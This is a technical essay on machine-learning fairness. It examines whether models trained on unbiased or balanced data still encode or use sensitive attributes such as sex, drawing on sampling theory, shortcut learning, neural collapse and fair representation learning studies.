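Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women have a disease, and researchers collect scans from 100 patients of each sex. The observed rates vary from sample to sample, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. About half of such samples show a gap of at least 5 points, and about one in seven shows a gap of at least 10. With 10,000 patients of each sex, the standard deviation is 0.65 points, and a gap of 5 points practically never occurs.

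Samples of any size rarely contain exactly as many ill men as ill women. The numbers are equal in about 6% of samples with 100 patients per group and in 0.6% of samples with 10,000 per group. Larger samples make the gap in illness rates smaller but don't remove it.

The medical datasets in the separability table show why dataset size matters. In PAPILA, which has only 420 images, the disease rates of men and women differ by 5 points. If the true rates were equal, the gap would still have a standard deviation of at least 4 points, so this one could easily be chance. The gap in MIMIC is only 3.7 points, but MIMIC has 183,207 X-rays, so chance can't plausibly explain it, even allowing for patients who had several scans.

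### From the sample to the model

A chance gap in disease rates doesn't by itself make a fully trained model use sex. Suppose the task features determine the label exactly, and a linear model has more training examples than features. The model then finds the correct weights, including zero for sex, even if sex happens to correlate with the label in the sample. Sex gets weight only if it correlates with the *noise*, the part of the label that the task features can't predict.

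Most medical labels contain such noise. At the first skin clinic, half of the lesions with irregular borders were malignant, and nothing in the images distinguished them from the benign half. In a small sample, the malignant ones might by chance come mostly from older patients, and the model would then give age some weight.

For linear regression, we can calculate how much weight an irrelevant attribute gets. Suppose the noise has variance 1, and the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model has p features and n training examples, the attribute's weight averages zero across samples, and its variance is

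1 / (n − p − 1)

The number of features matters because the model can learn the attribute's weight only from the part of the attribute that the other features don't reproduce. With 100 examples and 80 features, the other 79 features can reproduce most of the attribute by chance, leaving the equivalent of about 21 examples for learning its weight.

The table gives the standard deviation of the weight. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between the predictions for two patients with the same task features but attribute values of +1 and −1.

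| Examples (n) | Features (p) | Attribute's weight | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The attribute's weight has little effect on overall accuracy. With 100 examples and 80 features, it adds about 0.05 to an average squared error that is at least 1 because of the noise. The 79 other weights are just as unreliable and together add 79 times as much. But the errors they cause vary from patient to patient and partly cancel within a group, whereas the attribute's weight shifts the predictions for every member of the group in the same direction.

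The formula needs at least two more examples than features, so it doesn't cover networks with more parameters than training examples.

### Arbitrary harm and how resampling reveals it

Because the weight averages zero, it is as likely to be positive as negative. A model trained on one hospital's data might overestimate risk in men, while a model trained on another's might overestimate it in women. Averaged over many datasets, neither group does worse.

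For the patients of one hospital, however, the error doesn't average out, because it shifts the model's predictions for every man in the same direction until someone retrains the model on other data. Models that different developers train on the same public dataset also tend to learn the same chance correlations.

A developer with only one dataset can imitate new samples by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing examples from the dataset at random, allowing repeats, and training a new model on each draw. Suppose a model trained on 100 examples with two features gives an attribute a weight of 0.15. Across the retrained models, that weight would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 and would be negative about 7% of the time. This would show the developer that the true weight could well be zero. But bootstrapping would not correct the weight, which would still average about 0.15 because the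 retrained models all draw on the same 100 examples.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, applied this method to common fairness datasets. They trained 100 logistic regression models on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend. All 100 models agreed about one person and split evenly about another. To measure this, they define *self-consistency* as the probability that two models trained on different samples make the same prediction for a person. If B₁ of B models predict that a person will reoffend and B₀ predict that they won't, the estimate is

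1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models make the same prediction for a person and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary.

This instability also affects measurements of fairness. On COMPAS, the gap between the false positive rates of white and non-white people averaged 2.1 percentage points for logistic regression, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A researcher who trained a single model could easily find a clear disparity or none. When Cooper and colleagues combined many models trained on resampled data and withheld predictions on which the models disagreed, the groups' error rates were close in nearly every task.

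They suspected that small datasets were part of the cause, since most fairness benchmarks have fewer than 25,000 examples, so they also tested 244,107 mortgage applications in New York. In this dataset, the gap in false negative rates between Hispanic or Latino applicants and others averaged 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. The task and the type of model also differed, so sample size may not explain the whole improvement.

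Race may well be related to the outcomes in both datasets, so these experiments don't isolate an uninformative attribute. Some disparities also persisted. On Adult, the income dataset, random forests missed 11.6% of one outcome among men and 5.3% among women, and the models agreed less often about men.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures more directly how instability depends on sample size, using the width of the interval that contains a patient's predictions from resampled models. For patients whose true risk was below 10%, the logistic regression interval was 0.104 wide with 500 training examples and 0.033 wide with 5,000. It shrank by a factor of 3.2, close to the square root of the tenfold increase in examples. For a network with two hidden layers, the width fell from 0.205 to 0.076. With 500 examples, the network's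 interval for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50% was 0.491 wide, nearly half the range from 0 to 1.

Overall accuracy can hide this instability. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), two models trained on different resamples of the same chemistry dataset differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8% to 22% of individual predictions.

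Models trained on the same data can also disagree. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites a finding by Ganesh and colleagues that randomness in training alone substantially changes measures of group fairness. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) extends self-consistency to sets of models that are almost equally accurate. A developer who finds a disparity in one model therefore needs to vary both the sample and the random seed before attributing the disparity to the population.

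### When small errors add up

Errors in many small weights usually cancel, but *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) reports a case in which they don't. The paper defines *bias amplification* as a classifier predicting one class more often than that class occurs.

They created data with two equally common classes, one strong feature pointing to each class, and up to hundreds of noisy features that all pointed weakly to the same class. The best possible classifier would predict both classes equally often. But logistic regression trained with stochastic gradient descent gave the noisy features too much weight, so it predicted their class too often. The excess shrank as the number of training examples rose from 100 to 500 and then 1,000.

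In a version with 1,000 weak features, the classifier predicted the favored class 24.1 percentage points too often, or about 74% of the time instead of 50%. The bias went in this direction because the weak features pointed to the same class in every sample. The effect was smaller when logistic regression was trained with a different optimizer, L-BFGS, and a support vector machine (another linear classifier) showed little effect when trained without gradient descent.

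Leino and colleagues also removed the least influential features from the last layer of a network that predicted whether people had labelled a celebrity's photograph "attractive". This reduced the network's excess predictions of one class from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2 and slightly raised its accuracy, from 79.6% to 79.9%.

The weak features in these experiments carried some signal, so the result doesn't apply directly to an independent attribute, which doesn't predict either class in the population. It is more relevant to a slightly informative attribute. When data is scarce, a model might rely on such an attribute more than its signal justifies, and in the same direction every time.

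### Balanced labels that still reveal gender

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested what a network learns about gender when gender is unrelated to the labels. They used COCO, whose photographs are labeled with the objects they show, and imSitu, whose photographs are each labeled with one activity. They fine-tuned a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and did not train it to predict gender.

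To balance the data, they removed images until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. They then trained a second classifier to predict gender from either the true labels or the network's outputs, and called its accuracy *leakage*. Guessing would be 50% accurate because they used equal numbers of men and women.

An inaccurate network's predictions should reveal less about gender than the true labels do, because its mistakes weaken the link between labels and gender. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by randomly changing true labels until they were as inaccurate as the network's predictions, then measuring leakage again. The excess in the table is the network's leakage minus this adjusted figure. They measured the network's performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the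 network finds.

| Training data | Images | Leakage from labels | Leakage from outputs | Excess | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 22,826 | 67.72% | 70.46% | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, ratio below 3 | 17,474 | 62.00% | 67.78% | 10.28 | 52.60 |
| COCO, ratio below 2 | 15,473 | 56.77% | 64.45% | 9.73 | 51.95 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.15% | 63.22% | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, all | 24,301 | 68.26% | 76.93% | 20.47 | 40.11 |
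| imSitu, ratio below 3 | 21,143 | 68.11% | 75.79% | 19.81 | 37.64 |
| imSitu, ratio below 2 | 19,149 | 68.15% | 75.46% | 19.72 | 36.41 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.99% | 74.83% | 21.63 | 33.94 |

Balancing nearly eliminated the leakage from the labels, but the networks' outputs still revealed gender 63.22% of the time on COCO and 74.83% on imSitu. The gap between leakage from the outputs and leakage from the labels was about as large as in the original data. This result is stronger than the usual probe result because the information was in the networks' outputs, not just in their internal numbers.

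### Unlabelled features

Wang and colleagues think the cause is features that correlate with gender but have no labels, so nobody can balance them directly. Their example is children in pictures of cooking. In a hypothetical dataset, half of the women and half of the men could be cooking, but children could appear more often with the women.

| Images | Number | Cooking | Share cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
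| Women with children | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Women without children | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Men with children | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Men without children | 80 | 36 | 45% |

A model that uses only the presence of children would estimate a 62.5% chance of cooking when children are present and 41.7% when they aren't. Its estimates would average 54% for women and 46% for men, so its outputs would reveal something about gender even with more data.

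This dataset is biased under Jones and colleagues' definition, even though its labels are balanced. Once we know whether children are present, gender helps predict cooking, just as sex helped to interpret heart width. A model that also detected gender could correct its estimates so that they average 50% for both groups. The leakage here occurs because the model relies on a feature that correlates with gender without taking gender itself into account.

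Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give a real example from COMPAS. They selected 874 people for each combination of race (Caucasian or African-American) and outcome (reoffended or not), so half of each racial group had reoffended. They then trained a decision tree using only age and four counts of earlier offenses. It predicted that 34% of the Caucasian people and 46% of the African-American people would reoffend. Race was not an input, so the difference must have come from the other features.

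Tokas and colleagues also studied a balanced version of COCO with 6,156 images and 12 objects. When they hid the people in the photographs, a network that predicted gender focused more on unlabelled objects such as skis and ski poles. This supports the claim that balanced data can contain unlabelled signs of gender, but it doesn't show that a network trained to recognize objects uses them in the same way.

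### The loss of training data

Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, and F1 fell from 53.75 to 42.89. With fewer images, the network had less opportunity to learn what the objects look like, and chance correlations between gender and the labels were larger.

Even tiny chance effects could produce substantial leakage, because the second classifier can combine many outputs. If each output differed between men and women by a tenth of a standard deviation, independently of the others, a classifier that used one output would identify gender correctly 52% of the time. Accuracy would rise to about 67% with outputs for COCO's 79 objects, and to about 76% with outputs for 200 activities, roughly the number in imSitu.

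The table suggests that lost data can't be the whole explanation. The excess leakage on COCO was already 9.93 points with all 22,826 images, and it barely changed when balancing shrank the dataset by almost three quarters. But balancing may have reduced leakage by removing real correlations and increased it by leaving fewer images, with the two effects roughly cancelling.

Wang and colleagues ran other tests that bear on the cause. In the first, which used only the unbalanced data, blacking out the people reduced the excess from 9.93 to 5.29 points on COCO and from 20.47 to 10.08 on imSitu. Blacking out only the faces hardly changed it. About half of the excess therefore depended on the blacked-out area, which includes clothing and objects the person is holding, and the rest came from the background.

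Another test used adversarial training to remove gender information from the networks trained on balanced data. Leakage fell to 54.91% on COCO and 57.49% on imSitu, but F1 also fell by almost 4 points on each. If the networks had only been using chance correlations, removing them should not have hurt performance. The drop is some evidence that the removed features were useful, although adversarial training can also damage a representation in other ways.

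A third possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues measured leakage from the network's continuous scores but compared it with leakage from yes-or-no labels, which can carry much less information. This could produce excess leakage without unlabelled features or chance correlations. If the representation encodes gender, even random weighted sums of its numbers would probably reveal some of it. Tokas and colleagues found almost no excess leakage on their balanced data, but they used different networks and a different second classifier, and on COCO they used only 12 objects.

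### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations with a randomly assigned artificial attribute. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used such an attribute by inverting the colors of some images. Networks could recognize inversion almost perfectly, but when it was unrelated to the label, networks that classified the images showed no bias amplification on average. However, the training sets were large, and an average over many runs could hide effects in opposite directions.

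Hall and colleagues also correlated inversion with the label in CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, and trained networks on as little as a tenth of it. Amplification rose as the dataset shrank but fell again at the smallest sizes, where they suspect the networks were learning chance correlations instead of the real one. They did not report testing small samples with an attribute unrelated to the label, which is the case that matters here.

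For each combination of labels in COCO, researchers could add a mark about as visible as gender to a random half of the images. They could then train the same network separately on 6,156 and 22,826 images and measure how well its outputs predict the mark. Because the mark is placed at random, it has no real connection to children, skis or anything else in the photographs.

- If the outputs reveal the mark about as well as they reveal gender with 6,156 images, but much less well with 22,826, lost training data explains the result.
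- If they reveal the mark about equally well at both sizes, the scores are probably just passing on what the representation encodes.
- If they barely reveal the mark at either size, unlabelled features are the best explanation.

An easier test would be to split the balanced images into two halves, train a network on each, and compare the average scores each network gives images of men and women for each object. If children in the images lead one network to give women higher scores for kitchen objects, they should do the same in the other, whereas chance correlations would favor women for different objects in each network. Each network would need its own test images, so that accidents in a shared test set couldn't make the two agree. Those images would also need to be balanced by gender within each label, so that correct object predictions couldn't produce the agreement.

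## High-capacity models trained to convergence

Jones and colleagues doubt that underfitting and small samples matter much today, because developers train high-capacity models to convergence on large datasets. A high-capacity model can represent a very wide range of relations between inputs and labels, and training has converged when further steps barely lower the loss. They cite one paper in support, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). It gives good evidence that such models don't underfit, but it doesn't show that they ignore irrelevant information, and its main experiment suggests that they don't ignore it.

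### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues randomly relabelled every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned all the random labels. It classified 9.78% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, but it classified 85.75% of new images correctly. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Fitting random labels took only a few times longer than fitting real ones, and networks could do it even when random noise replaced the images.

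Zero training error is therefore very weak evidence about which features a network uses. The experiment is also a counterexample to the compactness assumption, taken literally. When labels are random, nothing in an image helps predict them, so a compact representation would be identical for every image. But to fit the labels, a network must represent images with different labels differently.

The assumption made by Jones and colleagues does describe unlimited data, where no network could memorize every label. But whether a finite dataset counts as "large" then depends on how much the network can memorize, and some networks can memorize a million labels.

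Medical labels are partly random in the same sense, like those for irregular lesions at the first skin clinic. To reach zero training error there, a network has to separate malignant from benign irregular lesions by some detail other than the border, which could be a sign of age. Stopping training earlier might avoid this. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, their networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

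*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks generalize well even though the set of functions they can learn isn't simple. Many different networks fit the same data, so the outcome depends heavily on which one training finds. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent finds a solution with small weights, which matters a great deal for redundant attributes.

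### Neural collapse

The best evidence for compactness comes from networks trained after their training error has reached zero. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this phase with three types of network on seven image datasets. They found that as training went on, the last-layer representations of training images with the same label moved towards a single point, and the points for different labels became equally far apart. They named this *neural collapse*.

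Complete collapse would erase any attribute that is independent of the label. If every ill patient had one representation and every healthy patient had another, the representation would contain exactly as much information about sex as the label does, which is zero if sex and disease are independent.

A collapsed representation would still contain some information about a redundant attribute, because the attribute correlates with the label. At the first skin clinic, it would contain 0.03 bits of information about age group, enough for a probe to guess the age group correctly 60% of the time. The type of border contains 0.19 bits, enough for 75%. Collapse therefore removes more of this information than the compactness assumption requires, which lets a network keep everything in the task features.

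However, Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, while researchers test probes on new patients. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse on both training and test images by dividing the spread of representations within each class by the spread between classes. This ratio usually fell close to zero on training images, but it stayed well above zero on test images for every dataset and network they tried.

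They also explain why complete collapse on new images is unrealistic. If a network mapped every new image to the point for its correct class, it would classify as well as any classifier could, even if it had been trained on only ten images. The representations of new men and women with the same diagnosis can therefore still differ after the training patients' representations have merged.

Models trained on large datasets may also not be trained to convergence. Hui and colleagues note that developers often train models on huge internet datasets for less than one full pass, so these models never reach the phase in which collapse occurs.

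### Fine structure inside a collapsed class

Collapse is never quite complete, even on training images, and the small differences that remain can be informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a network to predict only the pair. Its representations formed five tight clusters, as expected under neural collapse, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original categories.

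They then tried to recover the ten categories without the original labels. An algorithm split each of the five clusters in two, and a linear classifier learned the resulting ten groups. Once they had matched the groups to the categories, this classifier classified more than 93% of test images correctly, about as accurate as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

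This isn't quite the same as encoding sex, because a network has to detect both airplanes and dogs to recognize "airplane or dog", but it can detect a disease without detecting sex. Yang and colleagues also found that similar categories were harder to separate. When they trained a network on the natural groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped within the vehicle group, while buses, pickup trucks and trains were distinct from them. Male and female X-rays with the same diagnosis may be more like bicycles and motorcycles than airplanes and dogs, and so harder to separate.

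The result also depends on the type of network, since Yang and colleagues saw the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Long training makes differences within a class small compared with differences between classes, which supports the looser version of the compactness assumption. But Lemma 4.3 requires the mutual information to be zero, and long training doesn't reliably achieve that.

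### A redundant attribute that training never drops

A more serious problem with redundant attributes is that a classifier can keep *using* one even when its training loss is almost zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with a linear model and artificial data in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*.

Each example had a label y of +1 or −1 and 300 input features. One feature, the *stable feature*, equalled the label. Another, the *shortcut*, was 10z, where z was also +1 or −1 and matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The stable feature made the shortcut redundant, so the data were unbiased under Jones and colleagues' definition.

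Puli and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes. The training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, and the model classified every training example correctly. They tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was below 40%, although a model using only the stable feature would have scored 100%.

On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't. It would therefore have been right about 84% of the time on new data from the original distribution, so using the shortcut made it less accurate even under IID evaluation.

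### Why small weights favor the shortcut

The *margin* is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, and it is positive when the classification is correct. The loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is 0.31 for a margin of 1 and about 10⁻⁹ for a margin of 21. The loss never reaches zero, so once every example is classified correctly, training can always lower it by making all the weights larger.

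The weights grow without limit, but their proportions converge. Earlier work, which Puli and colleagues build on, proved that these proportions approach those of the *max-margin solution*, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

An invented example shows why this solution can include a redundant attribute. Suppose there are 100 training patients. The stable feature equals the label, and the attribute, which equals +10 or −10, matches the label for 90 patients. Each patient also has one personal detail of strength 10 that nobody else has. A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum of squared weights is 1. The max-margin solution has a sum of only 0.27 because it combines all three sources:

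| Contribution to the margin | 90 patients who match | 10 exceptions | A new exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Attribute | 0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Personal detail | 0.15 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.31 |

The attribute is so prominent that a tiny weight on it improves the predictions for 90 patients. The same weight worsens the predictions for the ten exceptions, but the model can easily memorize their individual details because there are few of them. A new exception has details the model has never seen, so the model misclassifies that patient.

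This example has more features than patients, but Puli and colleagues' run had fewer features than examples. Their model could still memorize the exceptions by combining the noise features. A suitable combination raises each exception's margin in proportion to the number of noise features, but disturbs the other examples only in proportion to the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when there are few enough exceptions, a prominent enough shortcut and enough noise features.

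In the two-feature example of underfitting, by contrast, long training removed the attribute's weight. That example used squared error, which penalizes predictions that are too large as well as those that are too small. With squared error, Puli and colleagues' data would also have only one perfect solution, with a weight of 1 on the stable feature and 0 on everything else. The result of training to convergence therefore depends on the loss.

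### Margin control

Puli and colleagues prove that when there are fewer features than examples, a linear model that gives every training example the same margin must rely on the stable feature alone. They designed several losses, which they call *margin control* losses, to encourage equal margins. Each loss falls as the margin grows toward a target, then rises once the margin passes it. The simplest version adds a penalty on the square of the model's output.

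They tested these losses on three real datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, it is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. In CivilComments, it is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives accuracy for the combination of label and shortcut where accuracy was lowest, when the developers had no shortcut labels for tuning.

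| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| With a penalty on the squared output | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| With a logarithmic penalty on the output | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |

The improvements suggest that the preference for large margins causes part of the problem in real networks too. It can't be the only cause, because the worst-off groups still had error rates above 20%. Gender may also help prediction in CelebA if some photographs don't show hair color clearly, in which case it isn't redundant.

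When Puli and colleagues did use shortcut labels for tuning, the best CelebA network trained with the ordinary loss came from the 13th epoch and had a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%. Its training loss was still about 0.4, so the best network was one that had not yet converged.

### Two ways a correlation gets into the weights

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the same puzzle in tasks they made as easy as possible. If the input contains only the stable feature and the shortcut, with no noise, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, even when the shortcut usually matches the label. They identified two properties of real data that cause the classifier to use the shortcut.

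The first is a *geometric skew*. Fitting more examples usually requires larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more unusual cases. A model can therefore save on weights by using the shortcut for the majority and other features for the few exceptions. Let q be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions without the shortcut, divided by the size needed to fit everyone without it. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight lies between

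1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1

If q is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. If q is 0.9, it is at most 0.11.

The other is a *statistical skew*, which comes from stopping training at any finite time. Early in training, the model learns the correlation between shortcut and label. The loss then becomes so small that later steps hardly change the weights. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's share of the output can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the share at step 1,000 would not halve until step 1,000,000.

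To isolate this effect in neural networks, they copied the majority examples until there were ten for every exception. Copies don't change which weights fit the data, so they add no geometric skew. These networks still relied on the shortcut more than networks trained on balanced data did.

Both effects disappear in these tasks when the shortcut matches the label exactly half the time. Likewise, the attribute in the 100-patient example gets no weight if it matches the label for exactly 50 patients. But more than a third of random samples would be at least as uneven as 55 to 45. At that split, the attribute contributes 0.05 to the margin and the stable feature contributes 0.50. Chance correlations can therefore affect such a model even when the task feature determines the label perfectly, although here the effect is too small to change the classification of any new patient.

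### More features than examples

A balanced sample may not be enough to prevent this. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear regression with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm.

Suppose there is one training example with task features (1, 0), an attribute value of 1 and a label of 2. Without the attribute, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights puts a weight of 2 on the first task feature, for a sum of 4. With the attribute, the smallest solution puts a weight of 1 on both the first task feature and the attribute, for a sum of 2. The model uses the attribute only because spreading the weight reduces this sum.

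Khani and Liang prove that this can happen even when the attribute and the label are exactly independent in the sample. For example, a sample might contain one ill man, one ill woman, one healthy man and one healthy woman, each with different task features. If those features are half as strong in the ill man as in the other three, and sex and illness are each coded as +1 or −1, their formula gives sex a weight of 0.375. The ill man is the hardest person to fit, and including sex helps the model fit him. If someone else were the hardest to fit, the weight could have the opposite sign, so for an independent attribute this looks like another chance effect.

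Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks on 1,000 pairs of handwritten digits. The task was to name the left digit, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. The networks were right for 92.7% of test pairs. But accuracy fell to 47.3% when the right digit was replaced with whichever one was worst for the network, so the networks relied heavily on a digit that wasn't needed for the task.

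Networks trained without the right digit scored slightly lower overall, at 92.1%, but higher on pairs with different digits, at 64.1% compared with 53.4%. The difference between the two kinds of network shrank as the training set grew, which fits what Jones and colleagues expected of large datasets.

Adding parameters doesn't have the same effect as adding data. In their 2025 analysis of ridge regression, Bombari and Mondelli prove that a model with a very large number of random features behaves like a linear model with a weight penalty. A penalty generally leads a model to give a redundant feature some weight, as in the underfitting examples, so a high-capacity model may act as if it were slightly underfit.

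### Memorizing features that are independent of the label

So far, attributes independent of the label have had little effect beyond chance correlations. But large models can also memorize such features of individual training examples. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) analyzes this for images that combine an object, which determines the label, with a background of random noise. Each image has its own background, unrelated to the label.

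One test for memorization is to give the trained model the background of a training image without the object. If the model's output still correlates with that image's label, the model has memorized the background.

Their argument compares the model with one trained on the same data minus that image. The second model has never seen the background, so its output for the background alone can't depend on the label. Adding the image to the training set changes the output for the full image by exactly the error the second model would have made on it. The output for the background alone changes by a fraction γ of that amount. This fraction, the *feature alignment*, measures how similar the background and the full image look to the model. It follows that

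covariance between output and label ≤ γ · √(test error) · √(variance of the label)

Here the test error is the average squared error on new images. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the variance of the label is 1. The covariance is then at most 0.15 if the test error is 0.25, and at most 0.03 if the test error is 0.01. A model that generalizes well therefore memorizes backgrounds only weakly. The proofs cover two simplified kinds of model, but experiments with ordinary networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

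Sex differs from such a background because half of the patients share it. Suppose half of the patients are ill, and fitting each patient pushes the model's output for that patient's features towards the patient's label. A unique background gets one unopposed push. Ill men push the output for the features that men share towards "ill", and healthy men push it towards "healthy". If sex and disease are unrelated, these pushes mostly cancel. Their average is typically about a tenth of a single push with 100 men, and about a hundredth with 10,000.

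The result therefore gives no reason to expect a model to learn a rule such as "men are ill". A rare attribute is closer to the background case. If only three patients in the training data belong to a group and all three happen to be ill, there are no healthy members to offset the association, and a model that memorizes these patients may treat the next member of the group as ill too.

Memorization is more likely to affect what a network encodes. To memorize individual patients, a network needs features that tell them apart, and sex is one of the most visible. The network could combine sex with other details to identify one unusual patient without using sex the same way for everyone else.

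In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues found that an attribute uncorrelated with the label still affected a network's accuracy. They tinted most of their cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, in the same proportions for both animals. When they tested the network on green images only, its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels. As with heart width, balancing the obvious attribute didn't make the data unbiased.

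### What fine-tuning inherits

Developers often start from a network already trained on other data and *fine-tune* it, meaning they continue training it on their own task. The attribute may then be in the representation before fine-tuning begins, as sex was in Glocker and colleagues' network for everyday photographs.

Training a model to convergence on a new task doesn't necessarily erase what it encoded before. Bombari and Mondelli (2024) note that in a linear model with more parameters than examples, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. It changes the weights only as much as it needs to fit the training examples.

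Suppose a model has 10,000 independent features of equal strength, and earlier training gave an irrelevant attribute a weight of 0.3. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the model fits them perfectly, but the attribute's weight is still 0.27 on average. With 9,000 examples, it would be 0.03. A prominent attribute such as sex would lose its weight sooner, because it affects the predictions more. Developers usually replace the last layer when the task changes, which removes any direct use of the attribute but leaves it in the representation.

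Experiments confirm that networks carry over more than the features useful for their first task. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on different CIFAR-10 images with real ones. The first stage couldn't teach them anything about the categories, but it helped learning in the second stage in some settings and hurt it in others. The harm came from later layers that had become too specialized.

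Hui and colleagues first trained networks on broad categories, such as animals and objects, and then fine-tuned them on more specific ones. Networks that had collapsed more during the first stage did worse in the second. Long initial training therefore seems to remove some details that the broad labels didn't require, so how much of this detail a fine-tuned network retains may depend on how long it was initially trained.

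When a pretrained network already encodes sex, the compactness assumption holds only if fine-tuning removes that information, even though the loss doesn't reward removing it. If the developers freeze the pretrained network, training can't remove the information.

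## What follows for methods that remove sensitive information

If the compactness assumption holds, fair representation learning (FRL) has nothing to remove on unbiased data. Jones and colleagues suggest that if the assumption fails because a model is underfit or has too little data, FRL might act as a *regularizer*, a constraint that rules out some solutions in advance. They add that developers who were confident their data were unbiased would have little reason to use FRL.

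### What removal could gain

The linear model with 100 training examples and 80 independent features shows roughly how much removing an irrelevant attribute could help when the sample is small. If one of the features is such an attribute, the model's average squared error on new examples is about 5.21, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. Removing that feature before training lowers the error by 5%, to 4.95. With 1,000 examples, removing it lowers the error by only 0.1%. FRL would probably gain less, because it has to learn from the same few examples which features reveal the attribute.

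Underfitting is a weaker reason to remove sensitive information. In the two-feature example, x₁ determines the label and x₂ reveals a redundant attribute. Stopping gradient descent at t = 1 leaves an average squared error of 0.129. Without x₂, the error at t = 1 is 0.135, because x₂ helps predict the part of the label that the model hasn't yet learned to predict from x₁.

FRL would do even worse. Because x₁ and x₂ are correlated, a representation that is independent of x₂ must also drop part of x₁. If both features are normally distributed, FRL's error can't fall below 0.25, however long training lasts. Unconstrained training reduces the error to 0.013 by t = 3.

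### The benchmark on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested FRL on the five medical datasets from the separability table, which give eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They trained models on four versions of each dataset (the original and three with added bias) using ERM, an adversarial FRL method, and an FRL method that removes the attribute only among patients with the same label. With five random starts each, this made 660 training runs.

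The IID test used the original data, treated as unbiased and split at random into training and test sets. In all eleven combinations, adversarial FRL lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups. The other FRL method showed the same pattern.

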